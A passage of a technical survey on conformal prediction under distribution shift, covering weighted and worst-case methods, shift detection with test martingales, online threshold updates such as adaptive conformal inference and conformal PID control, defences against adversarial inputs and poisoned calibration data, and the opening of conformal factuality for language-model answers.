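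Barber and colleagues suggest using the bound to choose sensible weights, which requires only a rough idea of the drift. They leave open whether users can learn from the data that the coverage loss is small. The bound also doesn't indicate whether coverage will be too low or too high. Because the loss is added to $\alpha$, a loss of 2 percentage points is a modest problem at an error level of 0.1 but can triple the error rate at 0.01.

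*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023) tests fixed weights that favor recent data on electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. With a 90% target, ordinary full conformal prediction had 85.2% coverage and the weighted version had 89.0%. The ordinary method had 89.9% coverage on the same data in random order, so the loss came from drift. A second test involved predicting how the Democratic vote changed in US counties in 2020, using counties in the Eastern time zone for calibration and the rest for testing. Coverage was 74.3% without weights. Giving more weight to counties with similar populations raised it to 82.0%, still well short of 90%. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends fixed weights to conformal risk control.

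### Sets for the worst case

A user can also state a maximum distance between deployment and calibration data, instead of weighting the data, and make the sets large enough to maintain coverage for any distribution within that distance. If the distribution of deployment scores is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the distribution of calibration scores, coverage at any threshold falls by at most $\varepsilon$, so running split conformal prediction at error level $\alpha - \varepsilon$ restores the guarantee. For example, if $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the user builds 95% sets to guarantee 90% coverage. Barber and colleagues mention work by Maxime Cauchois and others that uses f-divergences, a family of measures that includes total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

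This protects against changes in both the inputs and the relation between input and answer. However, $\varepsilon$ can't be determined from calibration data, and a large value makes the intervals useless. In the takeover example, the distance between the old and new scores is 0.3. Because this exceeds $\alpha$, a hospital that allowed for it would get infinite intervals, whereas the correct likelihood ratio gives intervals of plus or minus 3.2 days.

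### Data grouped by source

Data often come in groups, such as patients from several hospitals or questions from several users. A patient from a new hospital isn't exchangeable with the pooled patients of the old ones, because patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another. Hierarchical exchangeability may still be a reasonable assumption, meaning that the hospitals are exchangeable with each other and so are the patients within each hospital.

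*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method for patients at a hospital that isn't in the calibration data. The method gives each of the $K$ calibration hospitals a weight of $1/(K+1)$, split equally among its patients, and assigns the remaining $1/(K+1)$ to an infinite score that represents the new hospital. A hospital with 1,000 patients therefore has the same total weight as one with 20. At an error level of 0.1, the method needs at least nine calibration hospitals to produce finite intervals, so even 10,000 patients from five hospitals would give only infinite ones. The coverage guarantee is an average over new hospitals, and coverage at a particular hospital can be much lower.

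Mallick and colleagues extend the existing method so that it can use patients whose outcomes the new hospital already knows. If there are four such patients, the method randomly chooses a calibration hospital with more than four patients, removes it from the calibration set and assigns its size, say 50, to the new hospital. Two of the four known patients are used to adapt the predictions to the new hospital, and the other two contribute scores. The remaining 46 patients are imaginary and count as infinite scores, so they take up 46/48 of the new hospital's share. With so few known patients, most of the benefit must therefore come from the better predictions. The proof also requires that a hospital's size be unrelated to what its patients are like, which would be false if large hospitals received the hardest cases.

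### Detecting a shift

A hospital that eventually learns the true answers can test whether exchangeability still holds. It computes each new patient's conformal p-value from all the scores so far, and a small p-value means the patient's score is unusually large. Under exchangeability, with random tie-breaking, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A conformal test martingale tracks the capital of a bettor who wagers that the p-values will depart from this pattern.

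The gambler starts with a capital of $S_0 = 1$. Before each patient, the gambler chooses a non-negative function $f_t$ whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1, and the capital becomes $S_t = S_{t-1} f_t(p_t)$. If the data are exchangeable, the bets are fair and the expected capital never changes. Ville's inequality, which *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) uses to limit false alarms, then gives

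$$\mathbb{P}\{S_t \ge C \text{ for some } t\} \le 1/C.$$

If a hospital raises the alarm when the gambler's capital reaches 100, it has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it keeps testing. The gambler must choose each bet using only earlier p-values. According to *Betting on Moments* (2026), a martingale that used the full data would almost surely stay constant under exchangeability and so detect nothing.

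For example, let the bet multiply the capital by 1.5 when the p-value is below one half and by 0.5 otherwise. If a change makes 80% of p-values fall below one half, the capital typically reaches 100 after about 25 patients. But the capital shrinks steadily while the data are exchangeable, as *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) also describes. After 100 patients without a change, less than a millionth of it typically remains, and an alarm would then take about 100 more patients instead of 25. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews conformal versions of two classical procedures, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, which avoid this problem by, in effect, continually starting new bets. Some guarantees for these procedures limit how often false alarms occur, but not the chance of ever having one.

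An alarm shows that the data have changed, but coverage may be unaffected. In an exercise from the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the inputs are between 0 and 1 for the first half of the data and between 1 and 2 for the second half, while the correct answer is always 0. If the score is the input itself, every p-value in the second half is at most one half, so the gambler above wins every bet, even though a program that always predicts 0 would never be wrong. If the alarm reflects lost coverage, the hospital can recalibrate on recent patients or adjust the threshold continually, as the next section describes.

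Without true answers, the hospital can only bet on scores computed from the records, such as how far each record is from a typical one. These scores can reveal a change in the mix of patients. But if the hospital starts sending everyone home two days earlier and the records look the same as before, the p-values stay evenly spread and the capital does not signal a problem, even if every interval misses the true answer.

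## Updating the threshold over time: online conformal methods

The remedies for shifted data require the user to know something about the change, such as a likelihood ratio or a limit on its size. Online conformal methods do not, but they must keep receiving the true answers. Suppose a hospital forecasts each morning how many emergency patients will come that day and learns the actual number by midnight. An epidemic or the closure of a nearby clinic could change the numbers at any time, so the hospital adjusts its intervals every night according to whether the last one contained the actual number.

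Online conformal methods assume nothing about how the numbers arise, and an adversary could even choose them. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) point out in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* that guaranteeing coverage on each day would then require infinite intervals. These methods aim instead for long-run coverage, the share of days on which the interval contains the true number. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual conformal guarantee.

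The model can change as well as the data. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (Spencer, Nicholls and Caprio, 2025) studies programs on a quantum processor whose noise drifts over time. The same case can get different scores at different times, so the scores are not exchangeable even if the cases are.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the basic method. It computes each threshold from recent scores in the usual way, but with a working error level $\alpha_t$ in place of $\alpha$. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set on day $t$ misses the true answer and 0 if it contains it. The next working level is

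$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, a hit raises the level by 0.005 and a miss lowers it by 0.045, so nine hits cancel one miss. Here are five days that include an unlucky run:

| Day | Working error level | Threshold | Outcome | Change in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th percentile of recent scores | hit | +0.005 |
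| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5th percentile | miss | −0.045 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94th percentile | miss | −0.045 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5th percentile | miss | −0.045 |
| 5 | −0.030 | infinite | hit | +0.005 |

On day 5 the formula gives the 103rd percentile, which doesn't exist, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and the interval contains every number. The level doesn't return to zero until day 11, so the intervals for days 5 to 10 are all infinite. If the level rises above 1, the method returns the empty set.

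These two conventions are what make the proof work. When the level is below 0, the set contains everything, so the outcome is a hit and the level rises. When it is above 1, the set is empty, so the outcome is a miss and the level falls. No step is larger than $\gamma$, so a level that starts between 0 and 1 always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the first $T$ updates gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \text{err}_t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

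Since $\alpha_{T+1}$ is between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.05$, $T = 1000$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $0.95/50 = 0.019$. The proof involves no probability, so the bound holds for every sequence of patients.

Over 1,000 days, the error rate can fall below 10% by at most 1.9 percentage points. It can exceed 10% by at most 0.3 points, because $\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}$ is at most 0.15. The error rate is therefore between 8.1% and 10.3%.

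### The step size

The bound shrinks as $\gamma$ grows, but a large $\gamma$ makes the intervals useless. With $\gamma = 10$, the bound for 1,000 days is only 0.1 points. But each hit then raises the level by 1 and each miss lowers it by 9, so if the level starts at 0.1, the method gives infinite intervals on at least eight days in ten. With a very small $\gamma$, the level moves too slowly for the method to keep up with changes.

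Gibbs and Candès analyse this trade-off in a model where the environment changes at random but in a stable pattern. At any time there is an ideal working level $\alpha_t^*$, the one that would give an error rate of exactly $\alpha$. Their bound on how far each day's error rate typically is from $\alpha$ is smallest at

$$\gamma = \sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}|\alpha_{t+1}^* - \alpha_t^*|}.$$

If the ideal level moves by 0.00125 a day on average, this gives $\gamma = 0.05$. Nobody can observe the ideal level, so the formula mainly shows that faster change requires larger steps. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments because it kept the level fairly stable while letting it follow the shifts they saw. At that step size, the guarantee takes longer to become useful, and the error rate could still be as high as 12.1% after 1,000 days.

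One experiment used the adaptive method to predict the volatility of share prices, measured by the squared daily return. The method did well on all 12 stocks tested. The paper shows results for four on which a fixed error level clearly failed, including the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On these four, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed as close to 90% as it would if each prediction missed independently with probability 10%.

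The choice of score also affected coverage. The score was the residual divided by the predicted volatility. Without this scaling, the adaptive method's coverage swung much more widely, because the update had to correct drift that the scaling would otherwise have accounted for.

### The trivial solution

A hospital can achieve long-run coverage of exactly 90% without any data or model by giving an interval that contains every number on nine days, giving the empty set on the tenth, and repeating. Marginal coverage has a similar trivial solution, which is to return every answer with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise. Online updates can come close to the ten-day cycle, whereas ordinary conformal prediction doesn't drift towards the random version.

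*Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) considers a fixed step size, a fixed model and independent draws from one distribution. It proves that if $\alpha$ is rational, the updates infinitely often return useless sets, with coverage of either 0% or 100%. This happens because chance eventually produces a run of hits or misses long enough to push the threshold past every possible score.

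A good long-run average can also hide a period of poor coverage. The official US forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths came with 80% intervals. From late 2020 to late 2022, the intervals for California contained the true number 82% of the time, but during the first winter wave they missed it in eight weeks out of ten.

Summing the updates of adaptive conformal inference over any window of $k$ days shows that the error rate in that window differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(1+2\gamma)/(\gamma k)$. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and $k = 100$, this bound is 22 percentage points, which offers little protection during an epidemic.

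### Online gradient descent

A simpler update moves the threshold itself:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta(\text{err}_t - \alpha).$$

This update is online gradient descent on the pinball loss, the same loss used for quantile regression in the section on subgroups. Each step moves the threshold by $\eta$ times the slope of the latest loss, in the direction that lowers that loss. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani call the method quantile tracking. If all scores are between $-b$ and $b$, the error rate over $T$ steps is within $(b+\eta)/(\eta T)$ of $\alpha$.

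Adaptive conformal inference is quantile tracking applied to a transformed score, the new score's percentile among the earlier ones. Percentiles are bounded even when the scores aren't, so the coverage guarantee doesn't require bounded scores, but the method can produce infinite intervals. Quantile tracking on the original scores never does, because the threshold stays finite after any finite number of finite steps.

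In *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) place these results in a general theory. A sequence of updates is in gradient equilibrium if the average of its gradients tends to zero. This means long-run coverage for the pinball loss, and predictions that are neither too high nor too low on average for the squared loss. They apply the squared-loss version to predictions of hospital stays in Boston, correcting the bias within each ethnic group.

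Most online learning theory instead studies regret, which is the total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Regret per day can go to zero without long-run coverage, and long-run coverage can hold without regret per day going to zero. Suppose the score is 3 every day. A threshold of $3 - 1/t$ on day $t$ misses every time, although its average loss tends to zero. A threshold that repeats a cycle of 10 for nine days and 0 on the tenth has exactly 90% coverage, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ its average loss is 0.9 a day, whereas a constant threshold of 3 has zero loss. Low regret therefore rules out sets that swing between everything and nothing, and a user would like both low regret and long-run coverage.

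Several later methods use the pinball loss to choose the step size. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès run several copies of the update with different step sizes and give more weight to those that have done well recently. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) aims for low regret within every time window, which is not the same as 90% coverage in every window. Its algorithm, as described in the software paper *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), starts a new copy every day and retires each one after a limited time. Each day's threshold is a weighted average over the active copies. After a sudden change, the recent copies can gain weight quickly because their records contain few days from before it.

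### Conformal PID control

Engineers keep a machine at a set temperature or speed with PID controllers, which combine a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani adapt this idea to the error rate. Quantile tracking is the proportional term. The full method sets the threshold to

$$q_{t+1} = \hat q_{t+1} + r_t\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} (\text{err}_i - \alpha)\Big).$$

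The integral term $r_t$ grows steeply with the total number of excess misses so far. A second model, the scorecaster, replaces the derivative term with $\hat q_{t+1}$, a forecast of the right threshold for the next day. If the forecasting model is usually too low on Mondays, the scorecaster can learn this and widen the interval on Sunday night instead of waiting for a miss.

Long-run coverage holds with any scorecaster, even an inaccurate one. Once the excess misses pass a certain limit, the integral term makes the threshold larger than any possible score, so the next set must contain the answer. The limit may grow over time, but more slowly than the number of steps, so the average excess tends to zero. By the same argument, the method controls the long-run average of any loss between 0 and 1 that is 0 for the set of all answers and 1 for the empty set.

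They tested the method on electricity demand in New South Wales, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The forecasts came from a neural network that they retrained only once a day:

| | Adaptive conformal inference | Conformal PID |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (target 90%) | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Median width | 0.426 | 0.175 |
| 75th percentile of widths | 0.574 | 0.206 |
| 90th percentile of widths | infinite | 0.233 |

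Coverage was nearly the same, but about a tenth or more of the adaptive intervals were infinite, so the adaptive method partly resembled the trivial solution. The PID intervals were narrower mainly because the scorecaster predicted how the errors varied over the day. Angelopoulos and colleagues expect such large gains only when the original forecasts are imperfect, and warn that a scorecaster adds noise when the errors have no pattern to predict.

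For the COVID-19 forecasts, conformal PID raised coverage in California's bad ten weeks from 20% to 70%. Its scorecaster could use errors from other states, where the wave arrived at about the same time. Over the whole period, conformal PID's intervals were 37% wider on average than the official ones.

### Decaying steps and coverage within groups

If the data are stable, the hospital would like the threshold to settle down. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates achieve this with steps that shrink over time, such as $\eta_t = t^{-0.6}$. For independent draws and a fixed model, the threshold then converges to the correct quantile (if there is only one). The sum of the steps must be infinite, so that the threshold can reach the quantile from anywhere, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies out. For scores between 0 and $B$ in any sequence at all, the long-run error rate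 is still within

$$\frac{B + \eta_1}{\eta_T T}$$

of $\alpha$. The worst-case guarantee is looser, though. With $B = 1$ and $T = 1000$, these steps give a bound of 0.126, compared with 0.021 for a fixed step of 0.05. Small steps also react slowly to a late change, so a user who notices one can reset them to a larger size. The long-run guarantee survives as long as resets are rare and the steps don't shrink too fast.

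Angelopoulos and colleagues compared fixed and decaying step sizes on electricity demand and on shuffled ImageNet photographs. Long-run coverage quickly approached 90% with both. Coverage at each time step, estimated on held-out data, was much steadier with decaying step sizes. Over windows of 1,000 time steps, coverage looked better with the fixed step size, because that method follows a chance run of misses with overly wide sets that are sure to contain the answer.

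*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that also works for adversarial sequences. It has the right long-run coverage within each of several groups, which may overlap, and among the steps that used any particular threshold. The second property excludes the trivial solution, whose coverage is 100% on steps with an infinite threshold and 0% on the others.

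### Late, missing and partial feedback

All these updates rely on learning the outcome of each prediction before making the next. A company that runs a chatbot may learn days later whether an answer was right, and for most answers it never finds out.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies answers that arrive $\tau$ steps late. Its update uses the outcome at step $t$ to set the level for step $t+\tau$. With a delay of ten, the outcome at step 1 affects only the levels at steps 11, 21, 31 and so on. The method therefore runs ordinary adaptive conformal inference on ten separate sequences, each with a tenth of the data. If they all start at the same level, the bound is ten times as large. In the earlier example with 1,000 steps, it rises from 0.019 to 0.19.

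How much a delay matters depends on how long past errors remain informative, which is called the memory length here. If the correlation between forecast errors falls by a constant factor of 0.95 per step, it is still 0.60 after ten steps, but with a factor of 0.6 it is only 0.006. In simulations with errors of this kind, the delay divided by the memory length explained the quality of the intervals well. It explained the quality less well when the errors came in calm and turbulent periods.

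*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows for answers that never arrive and for delays of up to $D$ rounds, and finds that constants in its guarantees grow by a factor of $D$. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) considers adversarial data in which the true label appears with a fixed probability, and gives a method with guarantees for coverage and regret.

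The effect of missing answers on the guarantee depends on why they are missing. If the company checks a random tenth of its outputs and updates only after those checks, the long-run bound applies to the checked outputs. The unchecked ones should have about the same error rate, since the checked ones were chosen at random. User reports are not a random sample, so their error rate can differ from the overall rate. Suppose users report every hit but only half of the misses, and the updates keep the error rate among reports at 10%. For every 900 hits and 100 reported misses, there are another 100 unreported misses, so the real error rate is 200 out of 1,100, or about 18%.

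Feedback can also be incomplete for a single prediction. With bandit feedback, the system proposes one answer and is told only whether it was right. With semi-bandit feedback, it proposes a set and is told the true answer only if the set contains it. Quantile tracking can work with semi-bandit feedback because its updates depend only on whether the set contained the true answer. Adaptive conformal inference also needs past scores to compute its percentiles. The missing scores are the largest ones, so percentiles computed from the rest would be too low.

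Methods that compare several thresholds face another problem. A miss implies that every smaller threshold would have missed too, but it doesn't reveal whether a larger one would have succeeded. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) addresses this case. According to the paper, earlier work on partial feedback assumed independent draws from one distribution, the assumption that online methods were meant to avoid.

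## Inputs and data altered by an adversary

Online methods can handle an adversary only if they receive the true answers afterwards, and a calibrated image classifier usually doesn't. An attacker who can alter its test images can break exchangeability with changes too small to see.

Suppose an attacker adjusts the pixels of a cat photograph so that the classifier gives "cat" a lower probability. The true label's score rises but the calibration scores don't change, so the true label's score tends to rank near the top, above the threshold, instead of being equally likely to have any rank.

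Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, measured how much attacks reduce coverage on undefended image classifiers. They aimed for 90% coverage, used one minus the predicted probability of a label as the score, and attacked every test image with full access to the network. Coverage fell to 27% on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet. They limited each attack to a total pixel change of 0.125 for the CIFAR images and 0.25 for ImageNet, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.125 spread evenly over a CIFAR image alters each of its 3,072 numbers by about 0.002, less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. These are historical figures for undefended networks, not estimates for current systems.

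The earlier remedies for shifted data don't help here. A fall in coverage from 90% to 27% means the total-variation distance between clean and attacked scores was at least 0.63, so prediction sets adjusted for a shift that large would contain every label. A user could attack the calibration images in the same way to make them exchangeable with the test images again, but the threshold would then be right only for that attack.

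### Randomly smoothed conformal prediction

Gendler and colleagues instead limit how far any small change can move the score. Their method starts from a score $s$ between 0 and 1, averages it over many noisy copies of the image, and transforms the average:

$$\tilde s(x, y) = \Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[s(x + v, y)]\big).$$

Here $v$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If an attacker changes the image by at most $\varepsilon$, the new score rises by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$ for any network.

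The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and moving the image by $\varepsilon$ moves the whole cloud by $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the average score changes little. The average changes most when the score jumps from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The move then changes the average from $\Phi(a)$, for some number $a$, to $\Phi(a + \varepsilon/\sigma)$. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ turns this into a change of exactly $\varepsilon/\sigma$, which is the largest change possible for any score.

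The method therefore calibrates on clean images as usual and raises the threshold from $\hat q$ to $\hat q + \varepsilon/\sigma$. This preserves the coverage guarantee. The clean version of the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, so its true label scores at most $\hat q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever it does, that label scores at most $\hat q + \varepsilon/\sigma$ on the altered version.

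Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$, $\varepsilon = 0.125$ and the ordinary threshold corresponds to an average score of 0.80, which keeps labels with an average probability of at least 0.20. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.80) = 0.84$, the raised threshold is $0.84 + \varepsilon/\sigma = 1.34$. This corresponds to an average score of 0.91, so the set now keeps every label with an average probability of at least 0.09. For a photograph with 0.62 for cat, 0.21 for dog, 0.12 for deer and 0.05 for frog, the set grows from {cat, dog} to {cat, dog, deer}. Doubling $\varepsilon$ lowers the cut-off to 0.03 and adds frog to the set.

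More noise makes $\varepsilon/\sigma$ smaller, but it also makes the images harder to classify. Gendler and colleagues found that $\sigma = 2\varepsilon$ worked well with networks trained on noisy images. Under an attack designed for smoothed classifiers, smoothing alone, without a change to the threshold, gave coverage between 87% and 88% on the three datasets. Raising the threshold brought coverage slightly above 90%.

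### The sampling gap

The bound applies to the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Gendler and colleagues estimated this average from 256 noisy copies of each CIFAR image and 64 of each ImageNet image, and left a bound on the estimation error to future work. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, pointed out that without such a bound, the guarantee doesn't hold when the average is estimated.

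Bounding the error on every calibration image doesn't work well. With 10,000 images and 99.9% confidence in each bound, the chance that all of them hold is about 0.005% if the errors are independent. Yan and colleagues avoid this by using the estimated average itself as the score. Estimated averages of clean images are exchangeable, so ordinary calibration works, and only the new image needs error bounds: one between the estimated and exact averages of its clean version, and another for its altered version. By Hoeffding's inequality, each error exceeds

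$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at most $\beta$, where $N$ is the number of noisy copies. If $\hat q$ is now the threshold for the untransformed averages, computed at error level $\alpha - 2\beta$, the set keeps every label whose estimated average is at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\hat q + b) + \varepsilon/\sigma\big) + b.$$

With 256 copies and $\beta = 0.001$, $b$ is 0.116. In the cat example, this raises the cut-off from 0.80 to 1.09. No score exceeds 1, so the set contains all ten labels. With 10,000 copies, the cut-off would be 0.94, reasonably close to the 0.91 that exact averages would give.

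In experiments with the correction and 256 copies, the sets contained every label on all three datasets, which was 10 for CIFAR-10, 100 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Yan and colleagues made the sets small enough to be useful by changing the base score. They rank each score among those of 500 further held-out images, then apply a steep S-shaped function that pushes most scores close to 0 or 1. Few scores remain near the threshold, so raising it adds fewer labels. This cut the average set to 2.3 labels on CIFAR-10 and 26 on CIFAR-100. With a version of conformal training that simulates the smoothing, the CIFAR-100 average fell to 18. On ImageNet, they also needed a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's, and the sets still averaged 59 labels. Increasing the copies from 256 to 4,096 reduced the CIFAR-10 average only from 2.3 to 1.8 and took sixteen times the computation.

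### Tighter and cheaper bounds

The worst case behind $\varepsilon/\sigma$ is a score that jumps from 0 to 1, but the scores of the noisy copies often show no such jump. If all of them lie between 0.75 and 0.85, no shift of the cloud can push the average above 0.85, yet a bound that uses only the average of 0.80 allows 0.91. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) therefore uses the whole distribution of scores. The method computes the share of copies that score below each of several levels, bounds how far each share can move, and combines the results into a bound on the average. It also calculates the worst case on the calibration images, which takes one bound per calibration image instead of one for every label of every new image. The resulting sets were smaller than the original method's at every attack size tested, with the largest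 gains for large attacks.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, simplify this further by recording only whether each noisy copy scores at or below a cut-off. A label passes if, say, at least 60% of the copies do. Calibration picks the lowest cut-off at which enough of the calibration images' true labels pass. An attack with $\varepsilon/\sigma = 0.5$ can reduce a share of 60% to no less than

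$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.6) - 0.5\big) \approx 0.40,$$

so the robust set keeps every label for which at least 40% of the copies pass. This one number serves for all images and labels. Sampling still needs a correction, but yes-or-no results allow exact binomial confidence limits, which are tighter than the general inequalities. About 150 copies were enough for small sets on CIFAR-10, whereas the sets from the 2024 method grew considerably below 2,000.

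*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) replaces noise with neural-network verifiers, programs that calculate limits on a network's outputs over all inputs within a given distance of a given input. Verifiers need no sampling and can handle several measures of distance. However, they require access to the network's weights, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski note that verifiers are efficient only for a limited class of models.

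| Method | Access needed | Noisy copies per image | Reported set sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected average, with changed scores (Yan and colleagues) | outputs | 256 | 2.3 labels on CIFAR-10, 59 on ImageNet |
| Full distribution (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | outputs | 2,000 to 10,000 | all 1,000 labels on ImageNet with 2,000 copies |
| Single certificate (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski) | outputs | about 150 on CIFAR-10 | smaller than with the full distribution on every dataset tested |
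| Verifiers | weights | none | about twice those of the single certificate at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ |

The experiments differ in attack size and settings, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The single certificate looks like the best default for a large network, though running the model 150 times per image is still a lot for a system that has to answer quickly.

### Poisoned calibration and training data

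An attacker may be able to alter the calibration data instead of the test inputs. Changing $m$ calibration scores can move the threshold by at most $m$ positions among the clean scores. With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If an attacker replaces five scores above the threshold with very low ones, the threshold drops to the 85th smallest clean score, and average coverage falls from 90% to 85%. With 999 examples, replacing five scores in the same way would lower average coverage by half a percentage point.

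With 99 calibration scores and a 90% coverage target, the threshold is normally the 90th smallest score. A user who fears that an adversary has altered up to five calibration examples can use the 95th smallest instead, which can't be below the 90th smallest of the original scores. If nothing was altered, coverage is 95%, and the prediction sets are usually larger than the target requires. This method can handle at most nine altered examples, because ten would require the 100th smallest of 99 scores.

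This count allows an altered score to take any value. Zargarbashi and colleagues get smaller sets by limiting what the attacker can do to each example, such as changing its label or moving its pixels by at most $\varepsilon$, and computing the worst threshold the attacker could cause within those limits. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, two wrong labels lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 89.7% to 85.9%. The robust version kept coverage at 90.1%, but its sets averaged 1.62 labels instead of 1.41. A drop of nearly four points from two labels is more than the rank count allows for the 100 to 150 calibration examples they describe, so this experiment may have used fewer. For pixel changes of up to 0.12, sets averaged 1.84 labels when protected against three altered calibration images and 3.17 when protected against alterations to all of them. With a limit of 0.25, protection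 against alterations to all of them raised the average to 7.3 of the ten labels.

Poisoned training data can make prediction sets too large to be useful, but it can't lower average coverage as long as the calibration and test data are clean, because the guarantee holds for any model. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) considers attacks on both training and calibration data. It defines a set as coverage reliable if the attacker can't remove labels from it, and size reliable if the attacker can't add any.

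Partition-and-vote defences are designed to make it harder for an attacker to remove labels from a prediction set or add them to it. The user divides the data into, say, 15 separate parts, computes a prediction set from each, and keeps the labels that appear in at least eight sets. One altered example affects only one part. If "cat" is in 11 of the sets, an attacker has to corrupt at least four parts to remove it. If "ship" is in five, the attacker has to corrupt at least three parts to add it. But every part needs enough calibration examples, and the vote weakens the basic guarantee. When each set misses the true label with probability at most $\alpha$, the probability that at least half of them miss it can be as high as $2\alpha$, so without a further argument the user has to halve the error level of each set to keep the original guarantee.

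### What the methods assume about the adversary

The assumptions allow the attacker to know the model, the threshold and the defence, and to use any algorithm. The sampled noise must be fresh, because an attacker who could predict it could tailor the change to it. For their guarantee, Gendler and colleagues require that the clean images be exchangeable and that the user know a limit on the size of the attack.

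The first condition rules out an attacker who chooses which image to submit. Even without an attack, 90% coverage allows the prediction sets to omit the correct label for one image in ten. An attacker who finds such an image can submit it unchanged a thousand times, and every set will omit the correct label.

The limit on the size of a change also restricts which kinds of change the guarantee covers. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Gaussian noise protects against exactly the changes within a certain Euclidean distance. That suits faint disturbances spread across an image. A sticker that covers 5 by 5 pixels of a CIFAR photograph and changes each value by 0.5 makes a change of size 4.3, about 35 times the limit in the experiments, even though people can still recognize the pictured object. Subhankar Ghosh and others have proposed a weaker guarantee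 that, as Zargarbashi and colleagues describe it, holds for the average change within the limit instead of the worst one. Its prediction sets are smaller, but it may not hold against an attacker, who has no reason to choose an average change.

The limit is even harder to state for text, because a word can't change slightly the way a pixel can become slightly brighter, and the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "no" before "chest pain" in a medical question can change the right answer, while a complete rewording may leave it the same. Smoothing can work on discrete data by randomly flipping entries instead of adding Gaussian noise. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, in experiments on a network of documents, certified prediction sets against at most one added and three deleted entries per document. Some certificates for text classifiers state the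 limit as a number of edits, including CERT-ED, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cites.

A bound of a few edits would cover typing errors and swapped words. People who attack language models rarely stay within such a bound, because they can write the whole prompt or place a long passage in a document that the model will read. The argument for raising the threshold requires a nearby clean prompt that is exchangeable with the calibration prompts, and there is none when the attacker writes the whole prompt.

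## Removing unreliable claims from language-model answers

Conformal classification scores every candidate answer, which is impossible for free text because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{200}$ possible 50-word replies. Even if it were possible, the prediction set would be useless to someone who wants one reply, because it would contain countless rewordings of the right answer and of wrong ones.

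Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a way to keep the single reply. They let an answer stand for the set of all statements that entail it, meaning the statements from which it follows. If $y' \Rightarrow y$ means that $y'$ entails $y$, this set is

$$E(y) = \{y' : y' \Rightarrow y\}.$$

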